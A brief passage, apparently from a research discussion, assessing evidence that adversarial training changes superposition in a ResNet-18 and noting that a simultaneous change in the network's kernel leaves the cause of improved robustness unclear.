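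The evidence from a realistic network is also weaker than the evidence from toy models. Gorton and Lewis showed that adversarial training changes superposition in a ResNet-18, but they didn't show that changing superposition affects robustness. Adversarial training also changes the network's kernel, so we can't tell from this experiment which of the two changes makes the network more robust.
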